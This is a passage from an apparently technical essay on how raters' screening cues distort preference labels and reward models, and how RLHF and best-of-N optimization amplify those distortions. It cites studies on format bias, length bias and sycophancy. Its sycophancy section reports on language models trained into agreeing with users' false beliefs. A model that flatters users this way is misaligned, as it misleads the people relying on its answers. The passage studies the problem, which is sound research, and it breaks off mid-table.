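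The error can also go the other way. *Semiparametric Estimation of a CES Demand System* uses records from Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain that noted which products were on its shelves even when nobody bought them. In one week of March 1997, 26% of the 4,356 records for colas in individual stores showed no sales. An ordinary logit model can't explain a share of exactly zero, so researchers often drop these records or replace the zeros with a tiny number.

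When the researchers dropped the zeros, the estimated price elasticity was +4.78, as if raising the price by 1% increased sales by almost 5%. Replacing the zeros with tiny numbers gave +4.7 or +7.7, depending on the number. Models that allowed for a separate consideration stage gave elasticities between −1.13 and −1.37, so demand fell when the price rose.

According to the paper, selection caused the wrong sign. The colas that sold probably had some appeal that the data didn't record, such as a prominent place on the shelf. If an expensive cola needs more of this hidden appeal to sell at all, high prices tend to go with high appeal among the colas that sold. A model fitted only to those colas can attribute the effect of the appeal to the price.

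Since nobody knows the true elasticity for cola, the paper also tests its method on simulated data with a true price coefficient of −2. Dropping the zeros gave −1.29, replacing them with a tiny number gave −5.44, and the correction gave −1.97. The first two estimates are far off, but both have the right sign. In separate research on toilet paper sold at Dominick's, dropping the zeros also left the price coefficient negative. The upward-sloping curve is therefore an extreme case, although the cola paper reports the same pattern in other weeks and for laundry detergent.

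The cola study also assumes that nobody considered a product that didn't sell, though a few shoppers may have looked at an unpopular cola and decided against it. Preference data don't have this selection problem, because the developer keeps the losing answer as well as the winner. A cue can still get a coefficient of the wrong sign for a different reason, as in the earlier example of a maximum length.

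### Why a wrong model can still predict choices

Compensatory models often predict the choices of people who don't use compensatory rules, which is a strong argument that all this matters less than it seems to. The psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan argued in 1974 that a weighted sum tends to predict well when each feature always raises or always lowers the outcome, even if the weights are far from the best ones. In the GPS study described earlier, an additive model with unrestricted weights predicted nearly as well as the best screening rule.

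Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, worked out what should go wrong when a compensatory model describes noncompensatory choices. They then had people choose apartments from sets of different sizes, fitted logit models to the choices, and analysed records of how the participants made their decisions. As the size of the set changed, the use of attributes and the fitted parameters changed as the theory predicted. Predictive accuracy was also expected to fall, but the models predicted choices about as well as before.

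The earlier formatting example shows how a model can predict well with the wrong utilities. With a screening rate of one half and quality gaps of −2, 0 and 2, the fitted model gave quality a weight of 0.57 and formatting a bonus of 1.31, although the raters don't value formatting. The table compares the model's predictions with the actual votes, first on the kinds of pairs it was fitted to and then on other kinds.

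| Comparison | Formatted answer wins | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted pairs, Δ = −2 | 56% | 54% |
| Fitted pairs, Δ = 0 | 75% | 79% |
| Fitted pairs, Δ = 2 | 94% | 92% |
| Same raters, Δ = −5 | 50% | 17% |
| Both answers read, Δ = −2 | 12% | 54% |
| Both answers read, Δ = 0 | 50% | 79% |

On the pairs it was fitted to, the model's predictions are never off by more than 4 percentage points. It also picks the more popular answer every time, so it predicts 75% of individual votes correctly, the highest accuracy any model could reach on these pairs. A model with the raters' true values would predict only 63% correctly, assuming it guessed at random when the answers were equally good. A developer who compared the two models' accuracy on new votes from the same raters would therefore choose the one with the wrong values.

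This is possible because the votes depend on both screening and quality, and the formatting bonus is a good summary of their combined effect on these pairs.

The model's predictions become inaccurate when the new comparisons differ from the old ones in a way that the summary doesn't cover. If the answers change so that the formatted one is worse by 5, the model predicts that it will win only 17% of the time, well below the 50% floor that screening creates. If the way people choose changes, so that the same raters read both answers, the predictions are off by 42 points at Δ = −2 and by 29 points at Δ = 0.

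Predictions can also fail when a developer reuses weights fitted to a smaller menu on a larger one. Johnson and Meyer predicted choices well using weights that changed with the size of the menu. A reward model fitted to pairs keeps the same scores when it ranks sixteen answers, so their result doesn't guarantee that it will predict a rater's choice from sixteen.

### How much of this applies to pairs

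The exact figures from large menus don't apply to pairwise labels. The 32% bias depends on people discarding 90 of 100 alternatives, and the computer and cola elasticities depend on prices, competing products and the option of buying nothing. The worst gridworld class doesn't apply to ordinary rating tasks either, since a rater can't choose an answer that the developer doesn't know about.

The mechanism also applies to pairs, but raters have less reason to screen when they compare only two answers. If the raters in the formatting example screened in 10% of comparisons instead of 50%, the fitted model would give quality a weight of 0.85 and formatting a bonus of 0.29. Formatting would then make up for about 0.35 units of quality instead of 2.3. The reward model would make a modest but systematic error, giving a formatted answer the same score as a plain one that raters would prefer 59% of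 the time if they read both.

Pairwise labels on text with a known source also provide evidence, although it concerns mixed tastes and not screening. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) starts with two simulated annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. The dataset records which of two coffees won, but not who judged them. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither likes.

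They repeated the experiment with 32,768 pairs of sentences. One simulated annotator preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens, and the other preferred sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. A language model trained on their combined labels produced medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator would have. When the labels came from a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the same method learned to produce both. The failure therefore came from the method's assumption that one annotator had produced all the labels.

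Whether a rater screened is also not recorded, so a reward model could misread screened votes in a similar way. The comparison is loose, though, because the coffee drinkers disagree about what is good, while raters who screen on formatting may agree completely about quality and differ only in how much they read.

An error in the scores also doesn't always lead to a worse decision. In most of the gridworld trials, the robot's wrong beliefs did not change its choice of route enough to reduce its reward. A formatting bonus of any size has no effect on a choice between two answers with the same formatting. It matters when the system can choose between formatted and plain answers, or can learn to add formatting itself.

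## How training against the reward amplifies the error

Trained reward models give extra points for quick cues. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features one at a time: length, list structure, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, a language model took an answer to each of 100 questions, rewrote it to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to tone the feature down again. The study compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

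Four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges then evaluated such pairs. The models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. They disagreed least, about 15% of the time, on list structure, the feature closest to the formatting in the loan example, because people mostly preferred the lists too.

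The four reward models all learned from the same preference data, and a sample of 2,500 pairs from it is skewed in the same direction. When only one of the two answers had list structure, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

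Part of the difference between votes and models is simply that a reward model doesn't vote at random. A 65.5% win rate is a log-odds of 0.64. A reward model that learned exactly this bonus would score the list version higher in every pair with the same content, which is a preference of 100%. Any positive bonus would do this, however small. (This can't explain why people's average correlation was negative. On the isolated rewrites, people slightly disliked features that the models rewarded.)

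These studies measure cue biases but don't show that screening caused them. If the answers were otherwise equally good, the 65.5% figure could come from raters who screened on lists 31% of the time, or from raters who read everything and valued lists at 0.64. The figure could also mean that the answers with lists were better on average.

The direction of a bias also varies between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on correct answers to school maths problems, each in a concise version of about 171 words and a padded one of about 477. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, penalized them, sometimes so much that they preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same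 answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. Adding this hedge to the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average.

Raters can spot a hedge in the first line at a glance, so it could serve as a screening cue, but they might also have good reasons to dislike it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists other biases that researchers have found in reward models, including sensitivity to an answer's position and to redundant whitespace.

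### How a bonus turns into a habit

Suppose the starting model gives answer y the probability π₀(y). The distribution that maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty is

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers with a high reward become more likely, and a small τ exaggerates the differences.

Now add up the probabilities of all formatted answers and of all plain ones. If formatting is unrelated to everything else that affects the reward, the rest of the reward multiplies both totals by the same factor and cancels out of their ratio. That leaves

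odds of the cue after training = odds before × e^(bonus/τ).

When answers are equally good and raters screen half the time, the bonus for formatting is log 3, so training multiplies the odds of a formatted answer by 3^(1/τ). The table assumes that the model formats half its answers before training.

| Screening rate λ | Bonus | Formatted at τ = 1 | At τ = 0.5 | At τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
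| 0.25 | 0.51 | 62.5% | 73.5% | 99.4% |
| 0.50 | 1.10 | 75% | 90% | 99.998% |

At τ = 1, the trained model formats its answers exactly as often as raters choose a formatted answer over a plain one. With a smaller τ, it formats them more often than that. If raters screen in only one comparison out of ten, the resulting bonus for formatting is hard to notice in the data, but at τ = 0.1 it raises the share of formatted answers from 50% to 88%.

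These values of τ assume a reward on the log-odds scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ, so the τ in a training script is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. The formula also describes the exact optimum, and real training may stop well short of it.

A cue that comes in degrees, such as length, has no natural ceiling. In the earlier minimum-length example, the raters only wanted answers of at least 100 words, but the reward rose by 0.31 for every 100 words. Suppose the starting model's answers average 200 words, and each extra 100 words makes an answer about 39% rarer (an exponential distribution). Training against that slope alone raises the average to 290 words at τ = 2 and to 526 words at τ = 1. Below τ = 0.62, the reward for each extra 100 words outweighs their rarity, and the average has no limit. In practice, the growth would stop if output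 length were capped or if the reward model's curve flattened out for long answers.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers have the cue and the reward bonus for it outweighs every difference in quality. Best-of-N sampling then returns an answer with the cue whenever at least one of the N draws has it. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34% for four draws, 81.5% for 16 and 99.9% for 64.

### What the extra formatting costs

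More formatting doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. If formatting is unrelated to quality, KL-penalized training at a given τ improves quality as much with the formatting bonus as without it, because quality and formatting contribute separate factors to an answer's probability. The bonus lowers quality when the formatted answer isn't the best one available.

With a formatting bonus of 1.10, the optimizer gives up as much as 1.10 units of quality for formatting. At that limit, the formatted answer and the better plain one get the same reward, although raters who read both would choose the plain one three times in four. The loss can be larger when screening also lowers the weight on quality, as in the earlier example, where formatting made up for about 2.3 units.

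The section on misfit used three answers: a is formatted with quality 0, b is plain with quality 0, and c is plain with quality 2. Suppose the starting model produces each a third of the time. At τ = 0.5, training against a reward equal to true quality would raise the share of c to 96%. In the Bradley-Terry fit to the screened votes, however, a scores 1.48, c scores 1.49, and b scores zero. Training against those scores produces c only 49% of the time and a 48% of the time. The model still improves on its starting point because it learns to avoid b, but it also produces a more often, though a is no better than b.

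Best-of-N can lower quality in this way even when formatting is unrelated to quality. Suppose half of all answers have quality 1 and half have quality 0, and 10% of each kind are formatted. Sixteen draws almost always include a quality-1 answer. But with a bonus of 1.10 for formatting, a formatted quality-0 answer outranks a plain quality-1 answer, and the system returns a quality-0 answer 25% of the time. With 64 draws this falls to about 4%, because the draws usually include a formatted quality-1 answer. In this example, a larger N makes the returned answer more likely to be formatted but eventually reduces the loss of quality.

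Training also uses up the advantage that produced the bonus, because once every answer passes the screen, the cue wins nothing with raters.

A developer may not notice the drop in quality at first. Suppose training has moved a model from a plain answer of quality 1 to a formatted answer of quality 0. Raters who screen half the time prefer the new answer to the old one 63% of the time, so the new model would appear to be an improvement in a test against the old one. If a competitor then formats its own answer of quality 1, the new model wins against it only 27% of the time.

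Fresh labels on the trained model's answers help only partly. If all of those answers are formatted, the votes reflect quality alone, but they contain no information about the value of formatting. If the developer adds these new votes to the old data, the old votes still determine the formatting bonus. The bonus can even rise, as it did in the earlier example when pairs with matching formats were added.

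### From a few hundred labels to a trained model

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of preference pairs without bold text or lists, then added a few pairs in which the answers differed only in format and the label always favoured the formatted one. When pairs with lists made up 0.7% of the data (about 500 pairs at most), the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of pairs with bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

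The researchers assigned the added labels. These resemble the labels of raters who always screen on formatting, but raters who simply liked bold text would have produced the same ones. The experiment shows how few such labels can bias a reward model towards bold text when nothing else in the data contradicts them. Before the labels were added, the reward model already leaned towards bold text, with a starting figure of 57.5%, even though its preference data contained none.

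The researchers then trained language models against these reward models. One method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reinforcement learning step. For each pair, the reward model picked the best and worst of five answers from the language model. The starting model, a version of Llama 3, already used a lot of bold text and lists. DPO increased its use of both with every reward model tested, including the one trained on the data without formatting.

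Format bias was larger when the language model kept generating new answers during training. In iterative DPO, the model learns from one batch, writes new answers for the reward model to rank, and learns from those. After one round on 20,000 prompts, it had about as much format bias as a model trained once on 60,000, and later rounds increased the bias. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also produced more bias than training once with DPO.

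Zhang and colleagues explain that methods of this kind find the reward model's biases more efficiently because they keep exploring. Iterative DPO may also amplify those biases because Zhang and colleagues reset the KL penalty's reference point after each round, so the penalty never pulled the model back to where it had started. Under the odds formula, each round then multiplies the odds again in the idealized case. With a bonus of log 3 and τ = 1, a share of 50% becomes 75%, then 90%, then 96%.

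### What decides the direction

So far, formatting has been unrelated to the rest of the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop that assumption. Their subject is sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed, but the main theorem covers any behaviour that one can score. Let g(y) be 1 if answer y has the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then training changes its frequency by

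Cov(g, e^(r/τ)) / Z,

where the covariance is over answers from the starting model.

The proof starts from the frequency after training, which is the starting model's average of g·e^(r/τ) divided by Z, where Z is the average of e^(r/τ). The frequency before training is the average of g, which we can multiply and divide by Z. Subtracting it from the frequency after training then gives the covariance of g and e^(r/τ), divided by Z. In the formatting example at τ = 1, e^r is 3 for formatted answers and 1 for plain ones, so Z is 2. The covariance is 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and dividing by 2 gives 0.25, the increase from 50% to 75%.

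For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, the change can also be written as

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers with the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/τ) among answers with and without it. Training makes the behaviour more common if m₁ is larger than m₀ and less common if m₁ is smaller.

When optimization is weak, meaning that τ is large, the behaviour spreads if answers that have it get a higher reward on average than answers that don't. Its frequency changes by roughly p(1 − p) times that gap, divided by τ. For the formatting bonus at τ = 10, this gives an increase of 2.7 percentage points, which matches the exact figure.

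Under strong optimization, the type of answer with the higher mean reward can become less common. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which rare, very high rewards cause this reversal. Suppose, for illustration, that every formatted answer gets a reward of 1, while plain answers get 0 nine times in ten and 4 one time in ten. Formatted answers have the higher mean, 1 against 0.4. Under weaker optimization (τ = 10), their share rises from 50% to 51%, but under stronger optimization (τ = 1) it falls to 30%, because the few excellent plain answers dominate. So when a reward model can recognize outstanding content, stronger optimization can make a cue such as formatting less common.

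Best-of-N has its own version of the theorem. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers whose reward is no higher than that of y. If no two answers tie, the frequency of the behaviour changes by

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

For large N, U^(N−1) is close to zero except near the top of the ranking, so the result depends almost entirely on the top answers. If 10% of answers contain a cue and always outrank those without it, the formula gives an increase of 71.5 percentage points for N = 16, from 10% to 81.5%.

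### From the votes to the reward gap

The theorems about optimization take the reward as given. Shapira and colleagues also show when votes lead to a reward gap. They average the log-odds of the votes in favour of the behaviour over mixed pairs, in which one answer has the behaviour and the other doesn't. If Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the votes, this average equals the gap in mean reward.

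Winning most votes isn't enough to make formatting more common under weak optimization. Suppose nine out of ten formatted answers beat plain answers 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 2% of the time. Formatted answers then win 54% of the votes, but their average log-odds of winning is slightly negative, because the tenth answer's very low odds outweigh the small advantage of the other nine. Weak optimization would therefore make formatting a little rarer.

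Screening makes this way out less likely. Because of the floor under bad answers, the log-odds of a passing answer against a failing one can't fall below log(λ/(1 − λ)). At λ = 0.1, this minimum is −2.20, well above the −3.89 of an answer that wins 2% of the time. At λ = 0.5, it is zero, so the average log-odds always favours the cue.

However, screened votes often don't fit Bradley-Terry scores. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the average log-odds is 0.32 in favour of a behaviour, while the fitted reward is 0.07 lower on average for answers that have it. They also prove a limit on how far the two can diverge:

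reward gap ≥ average log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

Here ε is the average error in the model's predicted win rates on mixed pairs, and δ is a margin such that all actual and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ.

In the earlier example, with λ = 0.5 and quality gaps of −2, 0 and 2, the average log-odds is 1.37 and the predictions are off by about 2.5 percentage points on average. The most lopsided win rate is 94%, so δ is 0.06. With these values, the bound guarantees a reward gap of at least 0.92, and the actual gap was 1.31. The misfit is therefore too small to reverse the direction of the gap, and weak optimization is certain to increase formatting.

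### Testing the prediction on sycophancy

To test how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. In others, the user challenges a previous answer by asking "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers.

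The agreeing answers had a higher mean reward than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models, although the largest had nearly twenty times as many parameters as the smallest.

The researchers next tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They split the prompts by that sign and applied best-of-N with a different language model. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favored agreement, and less often on the others. After PPO training, the same language model was also more sycophantic than before.

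The reward gaps may partly reflect style, such as an encouraging tone, rather than agreement. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, and the paper notes that the comparison did not control for length or for how positive the answers sounded.

The theorems also apply to screening, since g can mark an answer as formatted. The experiment supports the theory's prediction about direction, which doesn't depend on why the reward has a tilt. But the 30–40% figure applies only to agreement, and only to these prompts and reward models. Shapira and colleagues also propose a different cause from screening. They suggest that raters may favour answers that feel supportive, or may share the user's misconception. In both cases the rater has read the answer and likes it.

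### Swapped labels and best-of-N

Random labelling errors have a different effect on optimization. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 comparisons, then trained reward models on the altered data. For the smaller of two architectures, accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, by 2.5 points with 20% and by 4.5 points with 30%. The average difference in reward between the chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were swapped. For the larger architecture, it halved at about 33%.

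Accuracy barely changes because it depends only on which answer scores higher. When label errors are random and affect fewer than half the labels, the better answer still tends to score higher, but by a smaller margin. A developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss that a fifth of the labels are wrong.

Wu also had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best one. The reward model trained on clean labels then scored the picks. Best-of-N selection raised the score by 0.335 when the labels were clean, and the gain shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, reaching zero when half were wrong.

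The paper's abstract mentions this loss alongside the claim that accuracy stays virtually unchanged, but the two results come from different levels of corruption. At 50% corruption, accuracy had dropped by 17.4 points, to chance, so any test would have revealed the problem. The experiment supports the weaker claim that some of the gain disappears while accuracy looks almost normal. The judge is also a reward model with its own biases, and using it favors the clean condition.

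Each reward model's own scores kept rising with N, even those of the model trained on half-wrong labels. This is bound to happen, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of four, whatever the scores measure. A rising reward is therefore no evidence of better answers. In the formatting example, moving from 50% to 100% formatted answers raises the average reward by 0.55 with no change in quality.

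Screening errors can make best-of-N worse than a random draw because they all favour the cue, whereas random errors like Wu's can at worst make it equivalent to one. Suppose half of a model's answers are formatted with quality 0 and half are plain with quality 1. Raters who screen half the time choose the formatted answer 63% of the time, so the reward model scores formatted answers higher. Best-of-16 then returns a formatted answer almost every time, so its average quality is near 0, compared with 0.5 for a random draw.

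Wu found that it matters which labels are wrong. With 30% of all labels swapped, swaps on the closest pairs reversed 40% of the smaller model's preferences on the test pairs, while swaps on the most clear-cut pairs reversed only 23%. Screening errors become more common as the passing answer gets worse, because there are more true losses to turn into wins, so they include many clear-cut pairs. But unlike screening errors, Wu's swaps did not all push in one direction, so the smaller effect on clear-cut pairs may not carry over.

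The model trained on labels that were wrong half the time still ranked answers partly by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Those labels contained no information, so raters' preferences or screening cannot explain this length bias. Some of the length bias in ordinary reward models may come from the model or the training process, and a developer who attributed all of it to raters would overestimate how much raters screen.

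In a separate experiment, Wu asked 50 people to compare AI answers and then justify their choices. On some trials, the page showed the rejected answer as if the person had chosen it, and people did not object 91% of the time. They may have read the answers shallowly or forgotten which one they chose. The experiment did not test whether they had used a cue.

### When the cue does not spread

Optimization amplifies a cue only if the reward gives it a bonus, and makes the cue rarer if the reward penalizes it. For example, training against the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested would tend to shorten answers to maths problems, even if the raters behind some older dataset had screened out short answers.

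The cue also doesn't spread when its link with low quality is strong enough to outweigh the bonus. If formatted answers to a certain kind of prompt are usually worse by 3, and the reward model's scores fully reflect this, they still score 1.90 lower after a bonus of 1.10. A model trained on many kinds of prompts can therefore learn to format more on some and less on others, as happened with agreement in the best-of-N test.

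The factor p(1 − p) gives another condition, which is that the model formats some of its answers but not all. If it already formats every answer, it can't format more of them, and if it formats none, training has no formatted answers to reinforce. A model that rarely formats its answers is much less safe than one that never does. Best-of-N can still raise the share of formatted answers at most N-fold, so if one answer in a thousand is formatted, best-of-16 returns a formatted one at most 1.6% of the time. KL-penalized training has no such limit. With a bonus of log 3 and τ = 0.1, the optimum raises the share from 0.1% to 98%, although a real training run might never sample enough formatted answers to get there.

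## Models that estimate screening and choosing separately

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so the effects of screening get mixed into that score, and optimization then spreads the cues that raters screen by. A model with two parts can estimate screening separately. One part predicts which options a person considers, and the other predicts which of those the person picks. A developer could then train with only the second part as the reward.

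Transport planners, economists and marketing researchers have built such models for decades. Most start from Manski's formula,

P(i) = Σ_C Q(C) · P(i | C),

where Q(C) is, as before, the probability that the person considers exactly the set C. For P(i | C), researchers usually take an ordinary logit model restricted to the options in C. The models differ mainly in how they describe Q.

### Constraints and cutoffs

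Swait and Ben-Akiva (1987), in *Incorporating random constraints in discrete models of choice set generation*, explained consideration sets by constraints that the researcher can describe only with probabilities. For example, travellers ignore the train if the station is too far to walk to, but nobody knows exactly how far is too far for each of them. Bierlaire, Hurtubia and Flötteröd (2009), in *An analysis of the implicit choice set generation*, give the usual version, in which option i survives with probability φ_i, independently of the others:

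Q(C) = Π_{i in C} φ_i · Π_{j not in C} (1 − φ_j) / [1 − Π_k (1 − φ_k)].

The denominator rules out the case in which nothing survives. The survival probability can itself follow a soft cutoff,

φ = 1 / (1 + e^(−ω(x − c))),

where x is the value of the cue, c is the cutoff and ω is its sharpness. With a minimum length of 100 words and ω = 0.05 per word, a 50-word answer survives 8% of the time and a 150-word answer 92% of the time.

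Because the sum over sets is awkward to compute, some researchers keep a single logit model and add log φ to each option's utility, which penalizes options people rarely consider. Bierlaire and colleagues compared this shortcut with the full formula for a person who always considers option 1 and considers option 2 with probability φ. If φ is one half and the options have equal utility, option 1 is chosen 75% of the time under the full formula and 67% under the shortcut. If option 2's utility is higher by 2, the figures are 56% and 21%.

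The shortcut fails because its penalty is a fixed amount of utility, here log 2 ≈ 0.69, which a good enough option can make up for. This makes it equivalent to the single-utility model with a cue bonus. An ordinary reward model with a separate formatting term would have the same problem.

Bierlaire and colleagues also tested both formulas on simulated choices, using the journeys in 5,607 survey responses about a proposed high-speed train in Switzerland. The simulated travellers always considered both kinds of train, but were less likely to consider the car the longer the drive, with a 50% chance at three hours. The full formula recovered the true values. With the most gradual cutoff, the shortcut underestimated the importance of cost by about 20% and of travel time by about 30%. These errors shrank as the cutoff became sharper, because φ was then close to 0 or 1 for most journeys, and the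 two formulas agree at those values.

The best-known version in marketing, from Gilbride and Allenby's *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules* (2004), gives each person their own cutoffs. It assigns zero probability to any option that fails a person's screen and applies an ordinary utility model to the rest. The estimation algorithm repeatedly draws plausible values for the unobserved cutoffs and the utilities. Each draw of a person's cutoffs determines which options survive, so the algorithm never has to sum over the possible sets of surviving options.

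Wamhoff and Baumgartner (2021), in *A CBC-approach accounting to screening from both sides*, refitted this model to the same camera data, in which 302 people each made 12 choices among six cameras or none. They compared it with a model without screening and with one that also allows maximum cutoffs. A positive price coefficient in the table means people prefer cheaper cameras.

| Model | Coefficient on −log(price) | Held-out choices predicted |
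|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0.693 | 44.2% |
| Minimum cutoffs | −0.138 | 45.6% |
| Minimum and maximum cutoffs | 0.388 | 45.2% |

In the model without screening, people seem to dislike high prices. When the model includes minimum cutoffs, 42% of them screen on price, and they slightly prefer the expensive cameras among those that remain. Wamhoff and Baumgartner think these buyers reject cameras they find too expensive, then take price as a sign of quality. When the model also lets people reject suspiciously cheap cameras, 67% do so, and the coefficient becomes positive again.

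The estimated choice utility can therefore change sign depending on which screening rule the researcher allows, while predictive accuracy barely changes. This did not happen with data on printers and smartphones, where the three models gave almost identical utilities. Both screening models also predicted held-out choices better than the model without screening, by about two points for printers and four for smartphones. *Probabilistic Subset Conjunctive Models* (2005), which treats screening as uncertain, reports that its models predict as well as linear ones but can imply different choices and market shares.

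Estimates of how many people screen also vary. Gilbride and Allenby put the share at 92% for the camera data, but Wamhoff and Baumgartner's version of the model gives 72%. Their version gives 82% for smartphones, although people saw only three phones and a no-purchase option, which is some evidence that screening can happen even in small menus. But this estimate is based on choices alone, and the respondents were students, whereas the camera study used camera owners and other users.

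### Models in which consideration does most of the work

The models so far put a logit model behind the screen. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, remove the randomness from that stage. The person has a fixed ranking, considers each option a with probability γ(a), and picks the highest-ranked option they considered. The probability of choosing a from a menu A is therefore

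p(a, A) = γ(a) · Π (1 − γ(b)), taken over every b in A that ranks above a.

To choose a, the person has to consider it and miss everything better.

For the loan answers, suppose the rater ranks the correct plain answer A first, then C, which is correct but has a slip in its opening line, then the wrong but well-formatted B. The rater considers A with probability 0.4, C with 0.8 and B with 0.9. If only A and B are shown, A wins 40% of the time and B 54%, and in the other 6% the rater considers neither and picks nothing. Adding C leaves A at 40%, gives C 48% and cuts B to 11%. A moves from behind B to far ahead of it, though the rater's ranking and probabilities of considering each answer have not changed. As with elimination by aspects, an ordinary logit model can't reproduce this reversal.

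All of this rater's mistakes come from overlooking answers, since they never pick the worse of two answers they considered. The rule also requires the option of picking nothing, which rating tasks often lack. Without that option, votes on a single pair are compatible with either ranking.

Akchen and Mitrofanov make the opposite simplification. They keep a general distribution over consideration sets but drop preferences from the second stage, so the person picks at random among the options they considered:

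P(i | menu S) = Σ Q(C) / |C ∩ S|, taken over every set C that contains i.

Akchen and Mitrofanov found that this model predicted about as well on real sales data as more general models that also rank the options within each set. They cite a stronger result from Hauser in 1978, in which consideration sets accounted for nearly three-quarters of the variation in choices and a logit model of preferences for a quarter.

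These results don't establish that screening matters more than choosing for raters, because in shops a large part of the first stage is whether a buyer knows the product exists. A consideration-only model can also make the reverse of utility misattribution, counting quality as screening. Suppose raters read everything and prefer one answer by 2, so that it wins 88% of the votes. A model that allows only screening and coin flips can fit those votes perfectly by estimating that 76% of raters screened out the loser and the rest guessed.

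### The formula for two answers

For a pair of AI answers, let w_i be the probability that answer i survives the rater's screen, and let u_i be its choice utility, meaning its value in a full comparison. If the two answers survive independently, there are four cases.

| Answers that survive | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Only i | w_i(1 − w_j) | i wins |
| Only j | w_j(1 − w_i) | j wins |
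| Both | w_i·w_j | the rater compares them |
| Neither | (1 − w_i)(1 − w_j) | the rater compares them |

The probability that i beats j is then

P(i over j) = w_i(1 − w_j) + [1 − w_i(1 − w_j) − w_j(1 − w_i)] · σ(u_i − u_j).

The first term is the probability that i wins by screening. The square bracket is the probability that screening doesn't decide the outcome, and σ is the probability that i then wins the comparison.

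With survival probabilities of 0.9 for B and 0.4 for A, only B survives 54% of the time and only A survives 4% of the time. In the remaining 42%, both or neither survive, and the rater compares them. If A is better by 2, B wins 12% of those comparisons and 59% of all votes. B's share depends a little on what a rater does after rejecting both. Swait and Ben-Akiva's denominator is equivalent to repeating the screening until something survives, which would raise B's share to 62%.

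Earlier sections used a different rater, who applies the cue to both answers with probability λ and otherwise ignores it. When exactly one answer has the cue, the two models can give the same choice probabilities. Setting w to 1 for the formatted answer and 1 − λ for the plain one gives λ + (1 − λ)σ(Δ), as before.

The two models give different predictions when both answers are plain. If a rater applies the cue to both answers, both fail and the rater compares them, so an answer that is better by 2 wins 88% of the time. Under independent survival with λ = 0.5, each plain answer has an even chance of surviving. Exactly one survives in half of all cases, and it is equally likely to be the better or the worse answer, so the better answer wins only 69% of the time. A developer who assumed the first model when the second was true would estimate a quality gap of 0.80 instead of 2.

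Independent survival fits a rater who glances at each answer separately and is sometimes put off, while the shared screen fits a hurried rater with a rule in mind. The shared screen is probably the better fit when answers appear side by side, since a rater can see at once that neither has headings, but raters may well screen in both ways.

### Fitting the model when nobody recorded the screening

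If each label showed whether the rater had screened, the developer could count the screened labels to get λ and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the rest. Labels don't show this, so expectation-maximization (EM), a standard algorithm for data with a missing variable, uses the probability that the rater screened instead. For the shared screen with one known cue, it works as follows.

1. Start with a guess for λ and for the scores.
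2. For each label, calculate the probability r that screening decided it. If the only passing answer won, r = λ / (λ + (1 − λ)σ(Δ)), where Δ is that answer's current lead in score. If the failing answer won, r = 0, because a rater who screened would not have picked it. If both answers passed or both failed, r = 0 as well, because the rater compared them either way.
3. Set λ to the average r over the pairs in which exactly one answer passed. Refit the scores with the usual logistic loss, giving each label a weight of 1 − r.
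4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The formula in step 2 is Bayes' rule. At λ = 0.5 and equal quality, the passing answer wins 50 votes in 100 by screening and 25 by comparison. So when the passing answer wins, the probability that screening decided the vote is 50/75, or 2/3. The next table gives this probability for other quality gaps, with λ still at 0.5.

| Quality gap Δ | Wins by screening | Wins by comparison | Losses | Chance that a win was a screening win |
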